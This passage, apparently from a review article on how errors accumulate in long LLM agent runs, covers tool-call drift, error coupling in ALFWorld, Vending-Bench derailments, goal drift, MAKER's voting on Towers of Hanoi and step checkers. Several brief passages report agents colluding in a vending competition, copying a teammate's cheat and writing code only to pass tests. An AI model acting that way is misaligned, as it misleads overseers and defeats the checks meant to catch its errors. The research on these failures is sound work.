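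For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used and counted calls to any other tool as off-path. The baseline chance of an off-path call was 18.1%, and it rose by 22.7 percentage points after another off-path call. Lee compared calls within the same run, so neither task difficulty nor a run's general tendency to make off-path calls can explain the increase.

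But an off-path call is not necessarily an error. An agent that chooses an unusual but workable method may need the same tool several times in a row, which would also make off-path calls cluster. The effect was nearly as strong in runs that succeeded (20.7 points) as in runs that failed (24.7), so most of it cannot be specific to failure. The share of off-path calls also need not keep rising. If only the previous call matters, it settles at 0.181/(1−0.227), or about 23%.

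Lee also found that agents used similar tools in the first half of successful and failed runs. A small difference appeared three-quarters of the way through, and a clear one only at the end. Lee concludes that agents drift off course gradually and rejects the idea that a single early error decides the outcome.

This late difference is compatible with the early decisive errors in the annotated runs because the two measures detect different things. The agent that built its website in the wrong folder used suitable tools but was mistaken about where it was, which a list of tool names would not show. The late difference may also be a result of failure. An agent that gives up before the last stage of a task never calls the tools that stage requires, which lowers its score at the end whatever went wrong earlier.

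### Coupling between step errors

Lin and colleagues measured how strongly step errors are linked in ALFWorld, the simulated household. Two small open models played 134 games about three or four times each, with a limit of 50 steps. A planning program calculated the distance to the goal after every action, so no human had to judge the steps. Lin and colleagues calculated the correlation between getting a step right and having got every earlier step right, where zero means no linear relationship and one means a perfect match. The table compares runs of the same game.

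| What counts as a correct step | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent does not move farther from the goal | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| The action is possible in the current situation | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| The agent moves closer to the goal | 0.395 | 0.265 |

The result depends about as much on how an error is defined as on what the agent does. Under the most lenient definition, the correlation is barely distinguishable from zero for Qwen and not distinguishable for Llama. The strictest definition may exaggerate the effect, because it counts ten more errors when an agent makes one wrong choice and then wanders for ten steps.

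Pooling different games inflates the correlation. For Qwen under the lenient definition, it was 0.079 across all games and 0.035 within games, so differences in difficulty between games accounted for more than half of it. Even this weak correlation affects calculations over long runs. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gives a 49% chance of an error-free run, but 62% of runs were error-free.

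The same study found little or no coupling between errors when steps did not depend on each other. The researchers asked four unrelated questions, on either school mathematics or general knowledge, in one shared context or in separate ones. The correlation between errors was close to zero in three of the four conditions and 0.089 for mathematics in a shared context (95% interval 0.023 to 0.159). One result of this size among four conditions is weak evidence of coupling. Three earlier answers may also be too few to reveal the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured after 100 turns.

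In ALFWorld, agents often regained the progress they had lost to an error but still failed the task. After a first error under the lenient definition, the distance to the goal returned to its earlier value in 60% of Qwen's runs and 63% of Llama's. But only 10% and 8% of the runs with an error completed the task, compared with 51% and 32% of all runs. An error may cause confusion that outlasts its immediate effect, or errors may be more common in hard games. Any delay also leaves fewer steps to finish the task within the step limit.

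### Why late steps are hard to measure

Few runs are still free of errors at late steps, so estimates of the first-error hazard there are very imprecise. Suppose researchers had 565 runs, as many as Rahman and colleagues collected for software repair, that all lasted at least 110 steps and had a constant hazard of 3% per step. About 27 would still be free of errors after 100 steps, and about seven of those would have their first error in the next ten. With seven errors, the 95% interval for the hazard would run from about 1% to 6% per step, so researchers could easily miss a hazard that had doubled or halved by that point.

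Lin and colleagues state this as a general rule. With N runs and a probability R of remaining error-free up to a given step, the uncertainty in the hazard at the next step is proportional to 1/√(NR). Because R shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of steps, keeping the same precision at later steps takes exponentially more runs.

Two selection effects distort late error rates in opposite directions, and collecting more runs would not remove them. As in the statistics of task success, easy tasks dominate the runs that are still error-free, which makes the late hazard look too low. But easy tasks also tend to finish early, so runs that last 100 steps come disproportionately from hard tasks or agents in trouble, which makes the late per-step error rate look too high. In ALFWorld, Qwen averaged 16 steps on the easiest type of task and succeeded 97% of the time, while on the hardest type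 it averaged 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. When harder tasks run longer, a plot of average error rate against step number would rise even if no agent got worse during a run.

### Sudden derailment

Some long runs go well until the model misunderstands something and does not recover. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending business. The individual decisions are simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. Every model had runs that derailed, and even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable, had some that failed badly. Typically the model misjudged its situation, for example by believing that an order had arrived when it had not, and then fell into a loop or abandoned the business. Models mostly stagnated well after their context had filled up, so a full context was not the direct cause.

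Wang and colleagues describe a shorter run with the same pattern. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a coworker where some code was. It renamed its own chat account after that coworker, sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Later versions of the vending test measure profit, which makes derailments harder to see. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated year with hostile suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the final balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs, which runs the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. In a newer competitive version, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines and could email each other. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average final balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI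 models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

Balances like these do not show how often runs break down. Five runs that each end with $10,000 have the same average balance as four that end with $12,500 and one that ends with nothing. Poor bargaining or strong competition can also lower the balance of an agent that never loses track of its business.

Whether the average error rate stays bounded depends as much on the chance of recovery as on the chance of derailment. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of derailing at each step, and gets almost every step wrong once it has derailed. If it never recovers, 63% of runs will have derailed after 10,000 steps, and the average per-step error rate will keep rising towards 100%. If a derailed run instead has a 1% chance of recovering at each step, only about 1% of runs are derailed at any time, however long they last.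 The average error rate is then bounded, but the error rate during a derailment is still close to 100%.

### Gradual drift

In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the failure built up gradually and no single mistake decided the outcome.

Goal drift is an agent's movement away from the goal in its instructions. Arike and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can happen over long contexts when something in the environment pushes the agent towards another goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer models in a stock-trading simulation, with instructions to maximise a hedge fund's profits. These models mostly kept to the goal under pressure, but when they took over a context in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often continued the drift.

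This resembles Vaid's finding that agents which rarely cheated when working alone usually copied a teammate's cheat after it had been accepted. In both cases, an agent that behaves well from a clean start behaves much worse after a bad history. Testing newer agents only from a clean start would therefore underestimate the error rate in a system where they inherit work from older or weaker agents.

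*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of goal drift. In binding drift, the goal and the thing it refers to are both in the context, but the model loses the connection between them as they become distant or less prominent. For example, an agent might remember to update a customer's account but update the wrong customer's. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from later contexts. Shortening the context may help with binding drift, but it cannot restore a missing goal.

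Drift is hard to catch because it "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions", as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts it. A checker that compares each action only with the previous one may miss it. As a made-up example, suppose a run fails once its goal has moved one unit from the original, and each step moves it by a thousandth of a unit. If every shift goes in the same direction, the run fails after 1,000 steps. If the directions are random, the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, so failure takes about a million steps.

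When an agent's goal drifts during a run, the measured error rate depends on the standard used. Every step may be right by the agent's current understanding of its goal, giving an error rate of zero, while the error rate against the original instructions rises as the goal moves and could eventually cross any threshold. Voting among copies of the agent would not prevent this if they all started from the same drifted notes. A bound on the error rate protects against gradual drift only if someone measures the errors against a fixed statement of the goal that the agent cannot change.

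## Systems built to keep the error rate bounded

An agent that keeps its whole history in context may perform worse as a long run goes on. Some engineers have built systems that withhold the history from the model, repeat each piece of work several times, or have a separate checker review it. Fault-tolerance proofs require a ceiling on the error rate, and these systems test whether a design can enforce one regardless of how the model would behave on its own.

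### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues describe MAKER, a system that solved Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without special training in reasoning. In earlier tests, much stronger models asked to write out a whole solution in one reply usually managed five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and failed with more.

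MAKER goes through the same cycle for every move:

1. It sends the model a prompt with the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with one move and the position that results.
2. It discards replies that run past 750 tokens or break the required format, which includes listing each of the 20 disks exactly once.
3. It collects replies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. In the full run, k was 3.
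4. It copies the winning position into the next prompt and drops everything else.

The prompt for the last move is therefore about as long as the prompt for the first, and it contains no record of earlier mistakes. That rules out self-conditioning and a growing context as causes of a rising error rate. Drift is also unlikely, because every prompt repeats the strategy.

To analyse the voting, Meyerson and colleagues make the pessimistic assumption that all wrong answers to a step are identical, so that they never split the vote. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, after w wrong votes and w + k right ones. Its probability is p^(w+k)(1−p)^w. Now swap right and wrong throughout. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is p^w(1−p)^(w+k). The second probability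 is always the first multiplied by the same factor, whatever w is, so the odds of a wrong decision are

((1−p)/p)^k

When this number is small, it is practically equal to the per-step error rate after voting. With a raw error rate of 0.2% and k = 3, it is about 8 in a billion, so a run of 1,048,575 moves fails about 0.8% of the time. The measured raw rate was lower, around 0.1% for replies of normal length. The table applies the formula to other raw error rates.

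| Raw error rate | Chance that the full run fails, k = 3 | Lead needed for a 95% chance of success | Average votes per move with that lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3 | 3.0 |
| 0.2% | 0.8% | 3 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 66% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 5% | practically certain | 6 | 6.7 |
| 20% | practically certain | 13 | 21.7 |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At a raw error rate of 1%, a lead of 4 is enough for a million steps and a lead of 6 for a billion.

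Voting on single moves is also much cheaper than voting on long sequences of moves, because two replies count as the same answer only if they agree on every move. At a 1% error rate, putting 100 moves into each call would roughly double the cost of the run, and putting in 1,000 would multiply it by more than 10,000.

These figures apply only if every move is equally hard. If a thousand of the million moves had a raw error rate of 5% instead of 0.2%, those moves alone would give a run with k = 3 a 14% chance of failing.

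### What the puzzle supplied

Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The prompt contained a complete plan, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other move and make the only other legal move in between. The entire state consisted of three short lists and the previous move, so each call could ignore the rest of the history without losing any information it needed. The moves were similarly difficult, and the error rate hardly changed as the number of disks grew. The researchers also knew the right answer to every step in advance, so they could measure p on a sample and choose k before starting the full run.

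Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program of a few lines can solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether a model can carry out a plan, and they expect planning to be harder to divide and vote on. In a first attempt at this, GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split a multiplication into smaller problems, voted on the proposals, and solved the pieces. With enough votes, it got every product of two five-digit numbers right and 95% of the products of two six-digit numbers. But a program can compare answers to a multiplication because they are exact, while two good plans for a software project may have no words in common.

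Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik cite MAKER as an example of the architecture their theory of agent networks favours, but note that the match is only structural. MAKER's success does not test their theorems, because the theorems cover missing answers and exclude confident wrong ones, while MAKER uses voting to outnumber wrong answers.

### A few steps that defeat the vote

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) applied one-move calls and voting to another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. In it, n red and n blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row, with one empty cell between them, and must swap places, which takes (n+1)² − 1 moves. The prompt again contained a full strategy, and the vote again required a lead of three. The table shows how often o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, solved the puzzle. The last column is for LEAD, the remedy the paper proposes.

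| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

A method that had worked for a million moves in Towers of Hanoi failed within 200 moves in Checkers Jumping, so the number of moves did not cause the failure. In Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at any step. In Checkers Jumping, its error rate was close to zero at most steps, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour it was above 50% at a few steps.

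When the error rate at a step is above 50%, voting can make an error more likely. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, that answer wins 77% of votes that require a lead of 3 and 98% of those that require a lead of 10. The average error rate can hide such a step. A run of 195 moves with one step at 60% and the others at 0.1% has an average error rate of 0.4%, about the same as the rate on an easy puzzle.

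At the hardest steps, o4-mini usually picked the right move but copied the board wrongly, omitting one red checker from a long row. GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, tended to add a blue one. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that MAKER's practice of discarding suspicious replies would catch mistakes that a model makes consistently, and they did not include it in their tests. But these mistakes produce a board of the wrong length, so a format check like MAKER's, which counts the disks, would have rejected them. The experiment shows a limit of voting more clearly than it shows a limit of MAKER as a whole.

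LEAD gives the model slightly more context at difficult steps. The model first generates several independent answers for the next move, and LEAD accepts the move if they all agree. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one. LEAD keeps only the sequences consistent with the moves already made and chooses the current move by a vote among them.

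This helps because some steps are hard only when a reply begins there. On the puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started from that step, 74% of the time when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two steps earlier. Cutting the context to a single step had removed something useful. The extra context uses more tokens, though. With o4-mini on the puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour, LEAD used more than four times as many tokens as plain voting.

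The remedy also relies on disagreement among the answers to reveal a hard step. With 17 checkers of each colour, copies of GPT-5.2 agreed on a wrong answer so often that LEAD would almost never have finished the puzzle. The researchers raised the number of initial answers from 17 to 70 to make disagreement more likely, and success rose to 80%. They could see that this was necessary because they had already measured the error rate at every step, but someone running an agent on a new task would not know which steps needed 70 answers.

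Which steps were hard differed greatly from model to model. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that a vote among different models might therefore succeed where a vote among copies of one model fails, but they did not test this.

### Votes that fail together

MAKER's own run contained at least one hard step, move 10,241, where the vote took 18 rounds to settle. If every vote had been wrong independently 0.2% of the time, the chance of a vote this long anywhere in the run would have been below one in a hundred billion, so the raw error rate at that move must have been far higher than average.

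Meyerson and colleagues print two wrong answers for this move. In both, the model read one peg's list from the wrong end and tried to move disk 13 illegally. It wrote down the resulting position differently each time, so the wrong votes were split between two answers, which made it easier for the right answer to get ahead.

Discarding suspicious replies reduced shared errors more than it reduced the average error rate. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. In one, the model tried to move a disk from under another, found three legal moves where there should have been one, and repeated its reasoning until it ran out of tokens. Such replies were too rare to change the average much. But if errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong at no more than one or two moves in the full run. This happened much more often when the program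 accepted long replies and repaired malformed ones. Rejecting both kinds of reply prevented some of these double errors.

Shared errors set a minimum error rate that adding more votes cannot lower. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, and all the other voters make the same mistake in 1% of those cases, the minimum is 5% × 1%, or 0.05%.

| Lead required | Error rate after voting, independent errors | Error rate after voting, 1% of errors shared |
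| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.28% | 0.32% |
| 3 | 0.015% | 0.064% |
| 6 | 0.000002% | 0.050% |

At an error rate of 0.05% per step, about 39% of runs would contain an error within 1,000 steps. To have a 95% chance of finishing a million steps at this raw error rate, at most about one error in a million could be shared by all voters.

Tests of ordinary size cannot detect correlations this weak. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini answer the same 10,000 random steps twice, and it got none of them wrong both times. At a raw error rate of 0.2%, each pass would contain about 20 errors. Even if a tenth of errors recurred, the test would have a 12% chance of showing no repeats.

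The flawless run is stronger evidence, but it is only one run. It shows with 95% confidence that the average error rate after voting was below about 3 in a million, whereas the formula for independent votes predicts a few in a billion. If shared errors had kept the true rate at one in a million, MAKER would still have had a 35% chance of finishing without a mistake.

Voting helped much less in a trial by Sinha and colleagues, who took a vote among several Gemma3-12B samples at each turn of their running-total task. The samples used about as many tokens in total as step-by-step reasoning would have. Accuracy improved only marginally, and reasoning did far better. One likely explanation is that all the samples were generated from the same history, including any wrong totals from earlier votes. Voting also cannot help when the model's most likely answer is wrong, which may happen more often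 without written reasoning.

### Clearing the context without losing the state

Clearing the context after every step is safe in Towers of Hanoi because the next move depends only on the current position and the previous move. Sinha and colleagues tried a milder version in which Gemma3-12B saw only its most recent turns. The smaller they made this window, the longer the model stayed accurate. But Mittal's method of shortening the context made models less reliable.

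The two results are compatible if the effect of shortening the context depends on whether it keeps the state needed for the next step. In the running-total task, the latest reply contains the whole state, so older turns can only do harm. Mittal's models also received a carried-over state, but they lost their earlier reasoning and may have needed some of it. A direct test would be to restore the missing reasoning to the short context and check whether performance recovers.

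Pushkin and Abbé compared one-move calls with calls in which the model made as many moves as it chose before restarting from the position it had reached. One-move calls generally worked better, so isolating each step had benefits beyond keeping the context short. GPT-5.2 was an exception on the larger puzzles, where making several moves in one call sometimes got it past a step that it would have got wrong from a fresh start.

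An alternative is to leave the context as it is and add a correct statement of the state. Serval tested this with the ledger task, using blocks of irrelevant text to disrupt the counter that Qwen3-8B had to keep. Without the added statement, the counter went wrong in 15 of 20 runs over 200 steps. When a line stating the exact count preceded every message, it went wrong in none. When neutral text of the same length replaced that line, it went wrong in 19 of 20.

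A single reminder did not reliably correct the model's count, since it was one correct line in a history with many wrong ones. In another set of runs, Serval gave the model the true count once, just after its first counting error. Of the 15 runs with an error, 4 stayed correct to the end. In 5, the model never returned to the true count and kept counting from its own wrong number. In the other 6, the recovery did not last or came too late to judge.

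Serval's reminders came from a program that counted the messages. Zhao's restart used a value from the answer key, and it brought the error rate on an arithmetic chain back to about that of a fresh task. Both experiments show that a model can use a correct state when given one, but not where an agent would get it. For a simple counter, a program that can supply the count makes the model's own counting unnecessary. There is no comparable source for an agent's understanding of why a test fails or what a customer wants.

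Agents that work on long tasks commonly compact their context. When the text approaches a limit, the surrounding program replaces the older part with a summary, which the model usually writes. *Context-Folding*, as *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes it, does this by subtask. The agent works on a subtask in a separate branch of limited length, then reduces the branch to a short summary. The main context grows by one summary per subtask instead of by every step. This slows the growth but does not stop it, unless the agent also condenses the summaries.

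Compaction shortens the context but adds a new kind of step that can fail. Suppose an agent compacts its context every 100 steps, and each summary has a 1% chance of omitting or distorting something that later steps need. After 10,000 steps, 63% of runs will have had at least one bad summary. Every step after a bad summary starts from the faulty text, which may still read well. Belcak and colleagues found that condensing reduced agents' accuracy little or not at all, which suggests that the risk per summary can be small on tasks of the length they tested. Their result does not show how small the risk would have to be for runs many times longer.

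A summary can also leave out an agent's old mistakes, and with them the fact that something still needs repair, as Pakhomov and colleagues' cleaned histories did. MAKER avoids this problem because the puzzle exists only as its position lists, so there is no separate environment that could differ from them.

### Do checkers get worse too?

Another approach is to let the run continue and catch its errors with a checker. The simplest checker is the model itself. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before processing each new word. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step did better at first, but the checking filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply than it did without checking. Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and they sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

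A separate checker can start with a fresh context, but it still has to read the run. If it misses a fixed share of errors, it reduces the error rate by a constant factor. For example, if the agent's raw error rate is 5% and the checker misses 10% of errors, 0.5% of steps still contain an error, provided that everything the checker catches is repaired. If the checker's miss rate rises to 40% on long runs, the remaining error rate rises to 2%, even though the agent's raw error rate is still 5%.

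*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models judge individual steps. People labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs of tool-using agents as helpful, neutral or wrong, and 20 models tried to reproduce the labels. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking, matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps, while two people labelling independently agreed on 89.1%. Gemini correctly identified the first wrong step, or found that there was none, in 65.8% of runs. Gemini and the strongest open model both tended to label too many steps as helpful, which is the more dangerous bias for a checker because it lets errors through.

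Every model did worse on the longest quarter of runs. Agreement on individual steps fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and success at finding the first error fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points. The thinking version of Gemini declined relatively little.

Part of the larger drop would occur even if checkers got no worse during a run. A checker that independently judges each step correctly 95% of the time will find a first error at step 5 in 77% of cases and one at step 15 in 46%. This does not explain the drop on individual steps, but the labelling rules might partly explain it. They count every step that depends on a mistake as wrong until the agent corrects it, so a checker that misses one mistake can be marked wrong on many later steps in a long run. The long runs also came disproportionately from hard tasks. The results show that checkers are less reliable on long runs, but not that length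 is the cause. The runs were short by current standards, averaging between 3 and 16 steps depending on the benchmark and the outcome.

*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a similar decline in two other collections, where seven models had to find the error that caused a run to fail. In 50 failed runs, annotators counted 331 errors besides the 50 decisive ones. The agents later repaired 62% of these other errors, 31% persisted to the end, and 7% were never repaired but had no effect. A checker therefore has to do more than find errors, since one that stopped the agent at every error would mostly interrupt it over mistakes it would have fixed anyway.

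These difficulties come from having a checker read a long run. A design like MAKER's could give the checker one step at a time, along with the state before and after it, so the checker's context would stay short however long the run lasted. This again requires a compact state that contains everything relevant, and the checker would also miss gradual drift.

### Work that a proof checker can verify

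Proof checkers in formal mathematics do not become less reliable as proofs get longer. In a language such as Lean, a small, fixed program can verify a proof one inference at a time, applying the same rules throughout, regardless of who wrote the proof or how many failed attempts came before.

A proof checker works at much higher error rates than voting does. Suppose a model proves a lemma correctly in 20% of attempts. If the failed attempts all gave the same wrong answer, a vote would almost always choose it. With a checker, the model needs five attempts on average, and no wrong proof is accepted. If its success rate falls to 2% late in the project, it needs 50 attempts on average, which adds time and expense but does not make the result less reliable. The agents can have any error rate below 100% on each step the proof requires.

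The checker also lets many agents build on each other's work without reading its history. An agent that uses a proved lemma needs only its statement, much as a MAKER call needs only the position of the disks. A false lemma cannot enter the shared record and mislead agents that later rely on it. The agents must still notice for themselves when a lemma is useless or a plan leads nowhere.

The checker compares a proof only with the formal statement, so if a definition is wrong, the agents can prove the wrong theorem without making a faulty step. People therefore still have to read the main statement and the definitions behind it. These are much shorter than the proof, and they do not change while the agents work, which protects the project's goal against drift.

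Software tests offer a weaker version of the same protection. Failing tests helped agents in Rahman and colleagues' runs recover from mistakes they had overlooked, but tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, so wrong code can still pass them all. An agent under pressure to pass may also write code only to satisfy the tests, as many agents in Vaid's experiments did.
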